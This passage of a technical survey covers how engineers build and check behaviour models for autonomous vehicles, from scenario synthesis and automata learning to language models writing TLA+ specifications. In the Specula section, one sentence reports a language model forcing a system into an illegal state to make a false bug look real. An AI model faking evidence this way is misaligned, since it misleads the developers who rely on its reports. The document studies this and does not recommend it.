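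The composed cash machine has 43 states after minimization, and the researchers' model checker found a deadlock in it. The user enters a password and cancels before the answer arrives, and the machine doesn't wait for it. When the machine next serves the user, it can't contact the consortium, which is still trying to deliver the old answer. The ordnance vehicle's tables have a similar gap where the operator recalls the vehicle just as a shell comes aboard. In both cases, someone gives a new command while an earlier action is still under way. The model checker shows the sequence of events, but the engineer has to decide what the machine should do with a late answer.

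Uchitel and colleagues also tried the method on a medium-sized industrial case, a software architecture for Philips television sets. They validated the synthesized models against a separate behaviour model of the same architecture. Magee had helped write that model too, so the comparison was not fully independent.

### A scenario that nobody wrote

Parallel composition can add behaviour even when the engineer has labelled every state correctly. Suppose two robots, each with its own operator, work on a site with a north track and a south track. The engineer writes two scenarios. In one, Operator 1 sends Robot 1 north and Operator 2 sends Robot 2 south. In the other, Operator 1 sends Robot 1 south and Operator 2 sends Robot 2 north.

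The engineer wants the robots to stay on different tracks. But each operator gives one order in one scenario and the opposite order in the other, so the synthesized model of each operator can give either. The two operators share no messages, and the composed system therefore allows four combinations:

| Order to Robot 1 | Order to Robot 2 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| North | South | Written scenario |
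| South | North | Written scenario |
| North | North | Composition |
| South | South | Composition |

The last two rows are *implied scenarios*. Nobody wrote them, but any set of components that can carry out the written scenarios separately can carry out these as well. A better rule for merging states wouldn't eliminate them. If both robots go north, Operator 1 and Robot 1 do exactly what they do in one written scenario, while Operator 2 and Robot 2 do exactly what they do in the other. None of the four receives a message that would reveal the difference.

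In *Incremental elaboration of scenario-based specifications and behavior models using implied scenarios*, Magee, Kramer and Uchitel (2004) use such runs to improve the scenarios and the model together. The engineer accepts or forbids each implied scenario. Two robots on one track may be harmless if the tracks are long and the robots can keep their distance, in which case the engineer adds the run as another scenario. If the run is dangerous, the engineer adds it as a *negative scenario* and has to change the design.

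One possible change is for Operator 1 to send Operator 2 a message identifying which track is taken. Operator 2 then picks the other one, so only the two intended combinations remain. Deleting the dangerous runs from the composed model would not be enough, because the four components can't implement the result without a message of this kind.

One limitation of implied scenarios, according to Uchitel's talk *Behaviour Model Construction and Elaboration* (2005), is that they address "a very specific aspect of behaviour". For the two robots, they expose the missing coordination but not what happens if a robot breaks down on the north track, because no chart includes a breakdown.

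### Asking about new runs

Some engineers would rather judge examples than label states. In *Scenarios, Goals, and State Machines*, Damas, Lambeau and van Lamsweerde (2006) build on their earlier synthesizer, which needs only simple message sequence charts and the user's answers. It generates new scenarios, and the user classifies each as an example or a counterexample of the desired behaviour.

The technique comes from grammar induction, in which a program infers the rules of a language from sample sentences. The tool arranges the known runs in a tree and tries to merge its states, one pair at a time. It rejects a merge if the model would then allow a run that the user has forbidden. If the merge would allow a new run, the tool can ask the user about it.

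For example, suppose an engineer gives two runs of an ordnance robot:

- fetch, home
- fetch, load, unload, home

The robot can go home after "fetch" and also after "unload". If the tool merges the states that follow these two events, the robot can collect a second shell before it goes home. The tool shows the engineer such a run, and the engineer accepts it. Merging the states after "fetch" and after "load" would let the robot go home loaded, so the tool shows the engineer the run "fetch, load, home". The engineer rejects it, which keeps the two states apart and reveals a safety rule that the engineer had forgotten to write down.

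The output is a state machine that allows every accepted scenario and excludes every rejected one. The tool then divides it into a model for each component, which can bring implied scenarios back. Even if the system model for the two robots contains only the two written runs, the separate models let each of the two operators give either order.

Damas and colleagues also found that the number of questions can become large, especially for web applications and other highly interactive systems, so in their 2006 paper they added goals to the synthesis. With a goal such as "a loaded robot never goes home", a tool could reject the bad merge without anyone's input. But the tool builds its questions from events in the existing scenarios, so it won't generate one about a flat battery unless some scenario contains a flat battery.

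### Leaving the gaps open

A set of scenarios determines whether some steps are allowed and leaves the others undecided, while an ordinary state machine either allows or forbids every step. Synthesis therefore loses the partial nature of the scenarios, which Uchitel's 2005 talk identifies as another limitation. *Enabling Requirements Elaboration Through Synthesis, Refinement, and Analysis of Partial Behavior Models* makes the same criticism and adds that closed models prevent engineers from refining a specification bit by bit.

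A *modal transition system* keeps the undecided steps separate. It has two transition relations over the same states, R for required steps and P for possible ones, with R ⊆ P. This gives each step one of three statuses:

- A step in R is required, so every implementation must offer it.
- A step in P but not in R is possible, and the engineer has yet to decide about it.
- A step outside P is forbidden.

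The engineer refines the model by adding an undecided step to R or removing it from P. When R = P, no step is undecided and the model is an ordinary state machine.

D'Ippolito, Fishbein and colleagues built a plug-in for the Eclipse programming environment that synthesizes modal transition systems from scenarios and safety properties. Roughly, the scenarios determine which steps are required, the properties determine which are forbidden, and the rest stay possible. Users can animate the model and check it against further properties. A property may hold whatever the engineer later decides about the steps left possible, fail whatever the engineer decides, or depend on those decisions.

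For the ordnance vehicle, a modal model could leave undecided the 31 combinations of mode and event that have no table row, including a shell coming aboard in Returning mode. The engineer would still have to go through them.

In *Supporting incremental behaviour model elaboration* (2012), Uchitel, Alrajeh and colleagues say they believe models are hard to build partly because traditional modelling doesn't suit developers, who work iteratively and often start from use cases and scenarios. Testing this would require a comparison between teams.

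### Saying what must happen

A message sequence chart shows a run that can happen. *Live sequence charts*, which Werner Damm and David Harel introduced, also let engineers specify what must happen. An *existential* chart requires only that the system can produce the run. A *universal* chart has a trigger, and whenever the trigger occurs, the rest of the chart must follow.

This changes how a tool generalizes from the Bystander scenario. As a universal chart, the scenario requires the vehicle to stop whenever somebody comes close and to stay still until the person has moved away. The chart doesn't mention a mode, so it applies in Fetching and Returning as well as in Carrying. The engineer who was thinking only of a loaded vehicle also gets the right behaviour for an empty one. The rule can be too broad, though. If a technician has to walk beside the vehicle to guide it through a gate, the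 vehicle won't move.

Engineers can run a collection of such scenarios directly, as *Embedding Scenario-Based Modeling in Statecharts* (Marron, Hacohen and colleagues, 2018) describes. At every step, each scenario declares which events it requests and which it blocks. The program picks an event that at least one scenario requests and none blocks, and the scenarios waiting for that event move on. A scenario must eventually leave a state marked *hot* but may remain in one marked *cold*.

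Their example is a small game in which a rocket must land on a moving pad. The pilot's scenarios move the rocket left or right unconditionally, and a separate scenario blocks moves into a wall. A designer can add a mountain by writing another blocking scenario, with little or no change to the existing ones. The authors have yet to measure how much this helps in practice.

Scenarios can contradict each other. One may require an event that another blocks. The conflict may appear only after an unusual series of events, so the engineer could run the scenarios for a long time without noticing it.

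### A game against the surroundings

Greenyer (2011), in *Scenario-based Design of Mechatronic Systems*, looks for such contradictions by treating the specification as a game between the system and its environment. The environment chooses what happens to the system, and the system chooses how to react. The system wins if every resulting run satisfies the scenarios. Greenyer also extends the charts with real-time requirements and assumptions about the environment, and his examples include rail vehicles from the RailCab project.

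ScenarioTools, which began in that work, later took a textual variant of live sequence charts as its input. Greenyer, Gritzner and colleagues demonstrate it on a cleaning robot in *A Scenario-based MDE Process for Developing Reactive Systems* (2017). The engineer writes *assumption scenarios* about the environment and *guarantee scenarios* about the system. One assumption is that the battery loses a unit of charge each time the robot enters a room without a charging station. Two of the guarantees are that the battery never runs out and that the robot eventually cleans every room that becomes dirty. A run satisfies the specification if it satisfies all the guarantees or violates at least one assumption.

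The tool builds a graph of all possible runs and solves a type of game known as GR(1). The winning condition has the form

(□◇a₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇aₘ) → (□◇g₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇gₙ),

where □◇ means "again and again, forever". If the environment keeps making each aᵢ true, the system must keep making each gⱼ true. When the system can win, the tool returns a strategy for it. Otherwise the tool returns a *counter-strategy*, which shows how the environment can always force a violation.

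A counter-strategy can expose a missing assumption. Suppose the ordnance vehicle has two guarantees: it never enters the base with ordnance aboard, and it eventually returns to the base after a recall. The environment can win by letting the vehicle load a shell and then making every attempt to unload it fail. The vehicle must then either enter the base loaded or stay away forever. The engineer may add the assumption that unloading at the pit eventually succeeds or, if that isn't true of the real machinery, change the guarantees.

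Even when the system can win, the scenarios may still allow bad choices. The cleaning robot's scenarios let it pick any adjacent room as its next destination, so if room 2 is dirty, the robot could shuttle between rooms 1 and 3 forever. The engineer has to add scenarios, such as one that sends the robot along the shortest path to the dirty room, until only winning choices remain. ScenarioTools can then generate Java code that satisfies the specification.

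Greenyer and colleagues ran the code on a small Raspberry Pi robot that followed lines on a grid. Their layout has three rooms and one robot, and the user could report dirt with an on-screen button. This shows that the whole process works, but the example is tiny. They admit that flaws can be hard to find and understand when the behaviour is spread over many scenarios, and that this version of the language had no real-time constraints.

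Because a broken assumption excuses the system from its guarantees, a controller may be able to satisfy the specification by making an assumption false. Suppose the specification assumes that a person who comes close to the vehicle eventually moves away. The controller could park across the only exit, so that the person can't leave, and would then not have to meet any of its guarantees. Bontemps (2005), in *Relating Inter-Agent and Intra-Agent Specifications*, calls an implementation *merciful* if it is correct and also always allows the environment to fulfil assumptions of this "eventually" kind. He shows that if the system can observe everything, finding a merciful strategy is not essentially harder than finding an ordinary one.

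### Scenarios with deadlines

Most of these methods deal with the order of events, but a vehicle that stops for a pedestrian also has to stop in time. *From Scenarios to Timed Automata* (Saeedloei and Kluźniak, 2017) adds timing constraints to the scenarios. The engineer supplies these scenarios and a mode graph, which shows all the possible orders of events. The method then produces a *timed automaton*, a state machine with clocks that it can reset and compare with constants.

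Their example is again a cash machine. The customer inserts the card at time t₀ and must enter the PIN between 5 and 60 seconds later, at time w, which gives the constraint 5 ≤ w − t₀ ≤ 60. The algorithm merges the scenarios' shared beginnings and endings to form a graph, and then replaces the times with clocks. Inserting the card resets clock c₁, and the constraint becomes 5 ≤ c₁ ≤ 60. A constraint on an event may refer only to the time of leaving a mode that lies on every path to that event, so the automaton never reads a clock before setting it.

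The automaton built from two scenarios has eight states and two clocks. In one scenario the customer enters the correct PIN at once, and in the other gets it wrong the first time. The automaton allows a run if the scenarios cover it and its timing violates none of them. The mode graph lets the customer cancel or enter a wrong PIN repeatedly, but no scenario covers these cases, so the automaton allows only one wrong PIN and no cancelling.

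Under this rule, the automaton forbids any behavior that the scenarios omit. Saeedloei and Kluźniak expect engineers to notice that the automaton allows too little and to add scenarios or loosen the time limits. The approach is safe as long as engineers treat the automaton as a draft. If the scenarios omit cancellations, model checking the automaton would prove nothing about customers who cancel.

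Saeedloei and Kluźniak call a set of scenarios *complete* if it meets five criteria. For instance, each scenario must lie on a chain of scenarios from the initial mode to the final one, and an event must have the same time limits wherever it occurs. These criteria ensure that the algorithm can build an automaton. A set that leaves out cancelling can still be complete in this sense.

### Questions that no algorithm can settle

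A single controller that commands both robots can always send them to different tracks, but two separate operators can't do this unless one sends the other a message. In general, it is much harder to find out whether separate components can meet a specification than whether one central controller can.

Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis study this in *Realizability and Verification of MSC Graphs*. A chart graph, like a high-level chart, shows which charts may follow which. It is *realizable* if separate components can produce exactly the behaviours in the graph. *Safe* realizability also requires that the components never deadlock, which *weak* realizability allows. A graph is *bounded*, roughly, if no component can get arbitrarily far ahead of the others while a loop repeats. Lohrey settled two questions that Alur and colleagues had left open in *Safe Realizability of High-Level Message Sequence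 Charts* (2002). Bontemps analysed live sequence charts.

| Question | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Is a finite set of charts weakly realizable? | coNP-complete | Alur and colleagues |
| Is a finite set of charts safely realizable? | Polynomial time | Alur and colleagues |
| Is a bounded chart graph weakly realizable? | Undecidable | Alur and colleagues |
| Is a bounded chart graph safely realizable? | EXPSPACE-complete | Lohrey |
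| Is an arbitrary chart graph safely realizable? | Undecidable | Lohrey |
| Does a given design satisfy a set of live sequence charts? | PSPACE-complete | Bontemps |
| Can one central controller satisfy them in any environment? | EXPTIME-complete | Bontemps |
| Can separate components satisfy them in any environment? | Undecidable | Bontemps |

Every known algorithm for the coNP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems can take exponential time. An EXPTIME-complete problem provably needs exponential time in the worst case, and an EXPSPACE-complete problem needs exponential memory. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every input, however long it runs.

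These are worst cases, and a tool may still handle many specifications that engineers write. But Bontemps found that his problems remain hard even for charts without alternatives, conditions or loops. His algorithm for separate components sometimes fails to find a design when a correct one exists, so if it finds none, an engineer can't conclude that the scenarios contradict each other.

### Which gaps would the methods find?

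The ordnance vehicle and the two robots contain several different omissions, and no method would expose all of them:

| Omission | How a method could expose or fill it |
|---|---|
| Both operators choose the same track | A search for implied scenarios finds the run |
| A shell comes aboard just after a recall | A modal model keeps the case undecided; a game solver finds a safe reaction if the safety property is a guarantee |
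| Somebody approaches the empty vehicle | A universal chart covers every mode; a modal model keeps the case undecided |
| The vehicle stays in Returning after an early recall | A game solver avoids this if "eventually Idle after a recall" is a guarantee |
| Unloading never succeeds | A counter-strategy shows that the guarantees need another assumption |
| The person sensor can report "Unknown" | No method finds this unless somebody adds the value |

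Inductive merging might reveal the recall problem or the bystander problem, but only if the tool happens to try a merge that produces the right question. Timed scenarios would help with a different kind of gap, such as a vehicle that stops for people but takes ten seconds to do it, though the engineer would have to supply the deadline.

Several rows also depend on someone stating a property. For example, a game solver without the guarantee about returning to Idle will accept a vehicle that ignores its operator forever.

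All the methods are limited to the events and values the engineer has named. A modal model can leave every combination of mode and event undecided, but only for those named events. A counter-strategy uses only the moves the engineer has given the environment.

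## Can a model be learned from the system or written by a language model?

If a vehicle's software already exists, a tool can get its examples by running the software, so an engineer doesn't have to write them. In *active automata learning*, a program sends sequences of events to a system, observes the responses and builds a state machine that accounts for them. A language model can also write a formal model directly from a prose description or source code.

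Specialists in model learning, robotics and trust discussed the learning approach at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in December 2023. The seminar report by Enkel, Jansen and colleagues, *Model Learning for Improved Trustworthiness in Autonomous Systems*, describes missing or outdated models as the bottleneck for rigorous analysis in practice.

### Learning a robot with two states

Much of the field builds on Angluin's L* algorithm, which uses two kinds of question:

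- A *membership query* asks whether the system accepts a particular sequence of events.
- An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed state machine behaves exactly like the system. If it doesn't, the answer has to include a sequence on which the two differ.

Suppose a robot can hold one shell and responds to the commands "load" and "unload". It rejects "load" when it is full and "unload" when it is empty. A sequence of commands is accepted if the robot can carry out every command in it.

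L* starts by testing very short sequences. The robot accepts "load" and refuses "unload". These results do not yet distinguish the robot's state before loading from its state after, so L* proposes a machine that can load repeatedly but never unload. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "load, load", which the proposed machine allows and the robot refuses.

The learner now knows that it should also ask whether the robot can load next. It adds this question to its table as a new column:

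| Commands so far | Accepted? | Still accepted if "load" follows? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| load | Yes | No |
| load, unload | Yes | Yes |
| unload | No | No |

The rows for "none" and "load, unload" are identical, so the learner treats them as one state, Empty. The row for "load" becomes the state Loaded, and the last row stands for all refused sequences. In the new machine, "load" leads from Empty to Loaded and "unload" leads back. This machine is correct, so the next equivalence query finds no difference and the algorithm stops.

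Inductive merging of scenarios works similarly to L*, but an engineer answers its questions, whereas the membership queries in L* can be answered by running the system.

### Why equivalence is only ever tested

A tester can answer a membership query by resetting the robot and trying the sequence. An equivalence query is much harder, because answering it with certainty requires knowing everything the system can do, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need to learn a model. Practical learners therefore use a set of tests instead.

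A model may pass every test and still be wrong. Suppose the robot's gripper wears out and cannot take any load after the fiftieth. The two-state machine matches this robot on every sequence of up to 100 commands and first differs at command 101.

The *W-method* is a way of choosing tests that is guaranteed to find any difference between the proposed machine and the real system, if the tester knows an upper limit n on the number of states in the real system. For a proposed machine with m states, the tests visit each state, try every sequence of up to n − m further events, and then add events that tell the states apart. With k different events, there are kⁿ⁻ᵐ sequences of the maximum length. An accurate model of the robot with the worn gripper needs 101 states, 99 more than the learner proposed, so the W-method would have to try 2⁹⁹ sequences of that length. The tester also usually doesn't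 know n when the system's internals are hidden.

### Learning from lane-change code

*On Provably Correct Decision-Making for Automated Driving* (Selvaraj, 2020), a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, describes how Selvaraj and three colleagues applied automata learning to code from Zenuity, a company that developed software for autonomous driving. The code tracks the stages of a lane change, and its inputs include a request to move left, move right or stay in lane. The group had earlier built a formal model of this code by hand to verify it.

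The code also calls functions elsewhere in the vehicle's software. The researchers replaced the results of these calls with ten yes-or-no inputs that the learner could set freely. They treated each combination of inputs as one event, which gave 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 events. Half of these could not occur in any state, leaving 1,536.

L* ran out of memory. After seven hours and about 500,000 membership queries, it had only a partial model with 8 states. The large number of events was a major obstacle. With 1,536 events, a W-method test that allows for just two extra states has to try about 2.4 million two-event sequences.

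A different algorithm, the Modular Plant Learner, finished in 68 seconds with a model of 37 states. It could read and set the program's internal variables, so it explored the states directly instead of inferring them from responses. This wouldn't be possible with software whose internals are hidden. The two algorithms' times therefore aren't a fair comparison, and the researchers didn't intend them as one.

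After merging states that behave identically, the researchers had a model with 6 states. It matched a 7-state sketch from early in the software's design, because two of the sketch's states behave identically. When the researchers entered the sequence of inputs that had triggered a known bug in testing, the learned model made the same mistake as the code.

The bug is good evidence that the model is faithful to the code, but a model that reproduces the code's bugs can't replace requirements. If engineers used it as the specification, the code would satisfy it and the bug would become required behaviour. To recognise the bug, they need a property that comes from somewhere other than the code. Zenuity had only limited specifications in prose, so the researchers didn't verify the learned model against formal requirements. Selvaraj admits that they validated it rather superficially, by inspection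 and simulation, and that they had picked code they already knew.

A learner that sets the ten inputs freely will explore combinations that can't occur in a real car, such as "the left lane is clear" and "a car is alongside on the left" both being true. A counterexample from the learned model might therefore be a false alarm, as with the reduced model of the weapons panel.

People still had to decide what to leave out and what to count as an event. Treating each input as a separate event produced only 23 events, but the number of states grew so much that the Modular Plant Learner never finished.

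### Uses for a learned model

A learned model can reveal unintended changes. At Dagstuhl, Bernhard Steffen and Falk Howar presented a system that combines learning, model checking and monitoring throughout a product's life, and shows the differences between versions as diagrams. Their example was an adaptive cruise control that students built in a one-year project.

Scale is a more serious problem for software that controls continuous motion. Bernhard Aichernig told the seminar that automata learning can't cope with most control problems. His group clustered similar states and then learned a state machine with probabilities on its transitions. The learned models were precise enough for computing controllers that solved simulated tasks such as landing a spacecraft. These benchmarks are much simpler than a street, and probabilities estimated from sample runs don't provide a guarantee for every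 run.

One of the seminar's working groups studied how to validate learned models. Enkel and colleagues write that somebody has to compare a model with people's expectations, with the system's real behaviour, or with both. The tests in L* only compare the model with real behaviour. Learning also requires a system that runs, so it can't supply the first model of a vehicle that is still being designed.

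### Parsing, passing and meaning

A language model can start from a prose description, before any code exists. Evaluations of its output measure three different things:

- whether the output parses, meaning that it follows the grammar of the formal language;
- whether it passes the checker, meaning that the model runs and satisfies the properties given to it;
- whether it means what the author intended or, for a model of existing code, describes what the code does.

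A model of the ordnance robot in which nothing ever happens would be useless as a description, but it would still parse and pass a check that the robot never enters the base with ordnance aboard.

Many of the evaluations use TLA+, a specification language in which an engineer defines an initial condition and a next-state relation, much like Heitmeyer's θ and ρ. Its standard model checker is TLC.

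### From prose to a model

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) reports more than 2,700 attempts by 30 language models to write 26 specifications from prose. Only 26.6% of the output parsed and 8.6% passed TLC. Some models replaced TLA+ operators with mathematical symbols that the parser doesn't accept, mixed in syntax from other languages, or left pieces of their reasoning in the specification. The models included small open ones, such as an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, so these rates don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

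Feedback from a checker improves the results considerably. *PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to plan a formal model and another to write it. A model checker then tested the result, and the system used any counterexamples to repair it, for up to five rounds. The main version used OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) for planning and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) for writing.

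The test set contained 40 systems with 133 properties in total. For each property, the user stated whether it should hold. A system passed if the checker's results matched the user's answers for every property.

| Method | Systems that passed |
|---|---|
| One language model, no planning or repair | 37.5% to 52.5%, depending on the model |
| Repair without planning | 60% |
| Planning without repair | 75% |
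| Planning and repair | 100% |

One example is a car with an owner, a key, a door and an engine. In the first version of the model, the owner could start the engine and get out, and the car could then drive off empty. The checker returned this sequence, and the repair prompt suggested a stricter condition for driving.

A score of 100% means that every model matched the user's answers, but a model can do that without capturing what the user wanted. There were only about three properties per system, and the repairs continued until the models satisfied those same properties. For the car, the properties were that the model never gets stuck, the key is never locked inside, and the car never drives without its owner. A car that can't drive at all and whose door never locks could satisfy all three. A fairer test would use additional properties that weren't used in the repairs.

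The planning model also adds conditions that aren't in the prose, such as that a car needs fuel before it can drive. This could help with the unwritten rules that people find hard to list, like the cleaner's rule about the child's drawing. But somebody has to review the additions, because a plausible condition may still be wrong for the system.

*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes a framework in which a language model writes both the state machine and the temporal-logic property. This saves more work but makes the check less independent. If the language model mistranslates "the robot may enter the base only when empty" the same way in both, the check will pass even though the state machine and the property are wrong.

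### From code to a model

When code already exists, a tool can measure meaning more directly by comparing the formal model with recorded runs. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) did this for eleven real systems. The simplest is a spinlock, which makes one part of an operating system wait while another uses a shared resource. The harder ones include Etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a log consistent across several servers.

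The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, in versions from May to August 2025, and scored the best of five attempts. They measured syntax, execution, invariants and *conformance*, which is the share of the code's actions for which the recorded runs fit the model.

All four language models did well on the spinlock, with conformance of 80% to 100%. On Etcd's Raft, only Claude Sonnet 4 produced a model good enough to measure. That model's conformance was 7.7% when Claude wrote it directly and 15.4% when Claude translated the code statement by statement. The translated model satisfied 92.3% of the invariants despite its low conformance, so satisfying the invariants was poor evidence that it described the real system.

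Cheng and colleagues also gave the language models recorded runs without any code, which is close to automata learning. None of the resulting formal models passed the execution checks. Across the main tests, the formal models violated 8.3% of the safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and 41.9% of the liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Some of the formal models still reproduced known bugs in five systems.

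The team later repeated the evaluation with newer language models, including Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reports that these models produced near-perfect syntax but averaged only about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants. It attributes many of the errors to "textbook modeling", in which a language model writes the standard version of a protocol instead of the version in the code.

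When servers in ZooKeeper elect a leader, a new vote from a server replaces its old one. Claude Sonnet's specification of this process kept both votes, as many textbook specifications do. A later vote count could then reach a result that is impossible in ZooKeeper. The specification was valid TLA+, so a syntax check couldn't reveal the mistake.

Comparing a specification with recorded runs has the same weakness as the tests in L*, because it can't cover behaviour that the runs don't include. SIGOPS reports a case in which no recorded run used a particular way of acquiring a lock, so there was nothing to compare with that part of the specification. A blog post also titled *SysMoBench* (2026) criticises the benchmark for its lack of variety, since five of its seven distributed systems are variations on consensus or leader election.

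### Stronger models and an unstated assumption

*Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (Dubray, 2026) tested four Claude models between May and July 2026 on writing specifications in JavaScript, which is far more common in training data than TLA+. In the first spinlock experiment, all four specifications passed the syntax, execution and invariant checks. But the one by Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, never left its initial state, so it satisfied the invariants without doing anything.

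The specification by Fable 5, the most capable of the four, didn't release the lock in any of the 11 comparisons with real releases. Dubray counts this as a modelling error, but the release works when the specification runs from its initial state. It failed in the comparisons because it depends on an extra variable that the test didn't set, so the result partly reflects the test's design.

The format of the specification mattered more than the language. When the language models only had to write a function that takes an old state and an action and returns a new state, all 40 specifications of the spinlock and a simple lock service passed every test. JavaScript had no advantage over TLA+ in a comparable format.

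Etcd's Raft was still difficult to specify in the simpler format. Each model wrote five specifications, which Dubray checked against 97 recorded transitions and against invariants. Dubray then gave the models the failures and one chance to repair the specifications.

| Model | Transitions reproduced at first, out of 97 | Specifications passing every test at first | Passing after one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
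| Haiku 4.5 | 49–93 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 83–95 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 83–93 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fable 5 | 95–97 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Three of Sonnet's five repairs also broke behaviour that had been correct, and one of them reduced the number of matching transitions from 95 to 59. A developer who rechecked only the reported failures would have missed these new errors.

Four of Fable's first specifications reproduced all 97 transitions but violated an invariant by letting a server mark log entries as committed before it had them. Fable had left out a safeguard and explained in a comment that a correct leader would never send a message that caused this. That is true, but the invariant check also tried messages that no correct leader would send. The instructions hadn't specified which messages to allow, so the specifications relied on an assumption that nobody had agreed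 to.

### A model of existing code for $57

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, also built by the SysMoBench team, that makes a language model check and repair its own work. The tool reads a system's code, documents and bug reports, proposes invariants and writes TLA+ models. It then compares the models with recorded runs, searches them for violations and tries to reproduce each violation in the real code.

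Checking a model against both recorded runs and invariants catches some bad repairs. When a model didn't match a recorded run of the Kudu database, the language model made the model more permissive, so that a server always overwrote the end of its log. The repaired model matched the run, but a search for invariant violations showed that a delayed message could now delete a committed entry.

With Claude Opus 4.8, checking a system took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57. The researchers had earlier spent months writing such specifications by hand. While developing the tool, they applied it to 48 systems and found 249 bugs. They had reported 89 of these, and developers had confirmed 68.

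On five of the systems, the tool scored perfectly on SysMoBench's measures and found 62 bugs. The same language model found 2 without the tool's checks. The results are impressive, but the same team created the tool and the benchmark. The tool also depends on a strong language model. With Sonnet 4.6, it found only 10 of the 62 bugs, and six times Sonnet broke the rules by forcing the running system into an illegal state to make a false bug look real.

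All 48 of the language model's formal models needed repairs, and the tool revised the invariants for 36 systems. Cheng and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that the final models are accurate or that the invariants cover everything that matters.

### Where does the cost go if proofs become cheap?

Language models can also write proofs for a theorem prover to check, and Cheng and colleagues' *SysMoBench* lists benchmarks for this task. Proofs are unusually safe to delegate because the prover checks every step and rejects any invalid one, whoever wrote it. No program can similarly check that a property expresses what people want. If proofs became easy to produce, most of the remaining work would be in building the model, writing the properties and validating them both.

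The saving would vary greatly between projects. It could be very large for seL4, where verification took most of the effort, though someone would still have to decide whether the code or the specification was wrong whenever they disagreed. It would be small for the Navy's cryptographic device, where the prover's running time was a tiny part of the work.

Specula relies on bounded searches and sample runs instead of proofs, but it is useful evidence about what happens when machines do most of the technical work. In one project, the tool checked part of the GCC compiler's runtime library in about six hours, and people then spent an hour and a half confirming two bugs. Writing the model came to take little effort, as did checking it. This goes against the idea that the model will continue to require the most effort, at least for software that already exists.

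Properties are harder to delegate. The tool cites code or comments as evidence for 87% of its invariants, often together with other sources, which raises the same difficulty as learned models. For example, MongoDB can report an entry as committed before saving it to disk, which breaks a standard rule of Raft. The tool found from the revision history that the developers had chosen this for speed, so it weakened the invariant to allow it. If the history doesn't explain such a departure, the code alone can't show whether it was a choice or a mistake.

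Developers of a new vehicle may have no code, recorded runs or revision history to compare with a draft model. A language model could turn their written description of the ordnance vehicle into a formal model in minutes, and a prover could show that the modelled vehicle never enters the base while loaded. The developers would still have to find out whether the vehicle stops for people on its way back.

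## How is a formal model run together with a physical simulator?

Heitmeyer and Leonard linked the SCR simulator to a three-dimensional one, which adds distance and motion to the model's runs. The tables alone don't determine whether a vehicle stops in time to avoid hitting somebody in its path. In the ordnance vehicle's tables, the drive turns off in the same step that mPerson changes to Near, but a real vehicle keeps rolling. Whether that matters depends on how fast the vehicle was going and where the person is standing.

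### What a requirements simulator leaves out

The SCR simulator's flat panel of switches and dials suited the attack aircraft because pilots already get much of their information from a panel. The operator of a ground vehicle, however, mainly wants to know where it is going.

The simulator also can't work out where the vehicle is, so the user has to supply the position. To simulate a trip home, the user changes the vehicle's place from Field to Base by hand. The run then contains only the arrivals the user thought to enter. If the navigation software would take a short cut through the base on the way to the disposal pit, the user won't discover it this way.

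### Connecting SCR to eBotworks

The program that NRL chose, eBotworks, is a simulator and testbed for software that commands unmanned vehicles. It handles locomotion and path planning. Heitmeyer and Leonard selected a wheeled ground vehicle and built a simulated world for it, with roads, packages and other vehicles. The two programs then work in a loop:

1. The operator enters a command through a customised front end to the SCR simulator. The operator can also enter changes in a measure of trust.
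2. The SCR simulator acts as the vehicle's controller and passes the command to eBotworks.
3. eBotworks plans a path and drives the simulated vehicle along it.
4. eBotworks sends the vehicle's status and location back to the SCR simulator.
5. The SCR simulator updates its state and checks the assumptions and properties, as it does in any other run.

The formal model itself is the controller in this loop. If the engineers had rewritten it in eBotworks, a mistake in translation could have made the simulated vehicle follow different rules from the ones the prover analyses.

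The programs communicate through shared files. This is a simple way to connect two existing programs, but engineers would have to rebuild the connection for each new simulator. NRL therefore planned to develop an interface for the SCR simulator and connect it to more capable simulators of another ground vehicle and of an unmanned cargo helicopter.

### The vehicle that came home loaded

Heitmeyer and Leonard ran a formal model together with a physical simulator on an explosive ordnance disposal task. The vehicle returned home with the ordnance instead of unloading it first. They say property checking during the simulation exposed the error.

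The flaw was in the model of the vehicle's behaviour, and the display made it easy to understand. A bomb disposal expert who has never read an SCR table can see that a vehicle shouldn't drive into the base with a shell on board. The flaw was also found at a good time, while the Navy vehicle was still under development.

The result is weak evidence for three-dimensional simulation, though. It concerns one vehicle and one error, and the slides don't compare the method with model checking alone. The property involves only whether the vehicle is loaded and whether it is in the base. A model checker could find such a violation without representing roads or speeds, as long as the model describes how the vehicle can get from one place to another. It would also cover runs that nobody simulated. A better test would be an error that depends on motion, such as a stop command that is correct in the tables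 but comes too late for the vehicle's speed. The main reason for showing the vehicle in motion was to let operators judge whether it would help them, but the slides report no trial in which they did so.

### Who advances time?

Running several simulators together as one system is called *co-simulation*. This is difficult in NRL's case because the SCR simulator takes a step when something happens, whereas a motion simulator takes a step when time has passed, so something has to keep them synchronized.

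Many co-simulations use a separate program, the *orchestrator*, to run the simulators together. For continuous systems, *An Empirical Survey on Co-simulation* (2019) describes an orchestrator that sets each simulator's inputs from the others' outputs and runs it for a given interval of simulated time, called the communication step. The step can be fixed in advance or adapted during the run. In a co-simulation of discrete systems, the simulators exchange events instead. A controller coupled to a moving vehicle needs both kinds of co-simulation. *MOSAIK 3.0* (2024) describes a co-simulation framework for energy systems that lets users combine time-based and event-based simulators, and adds a hybrid type that behaves as both.

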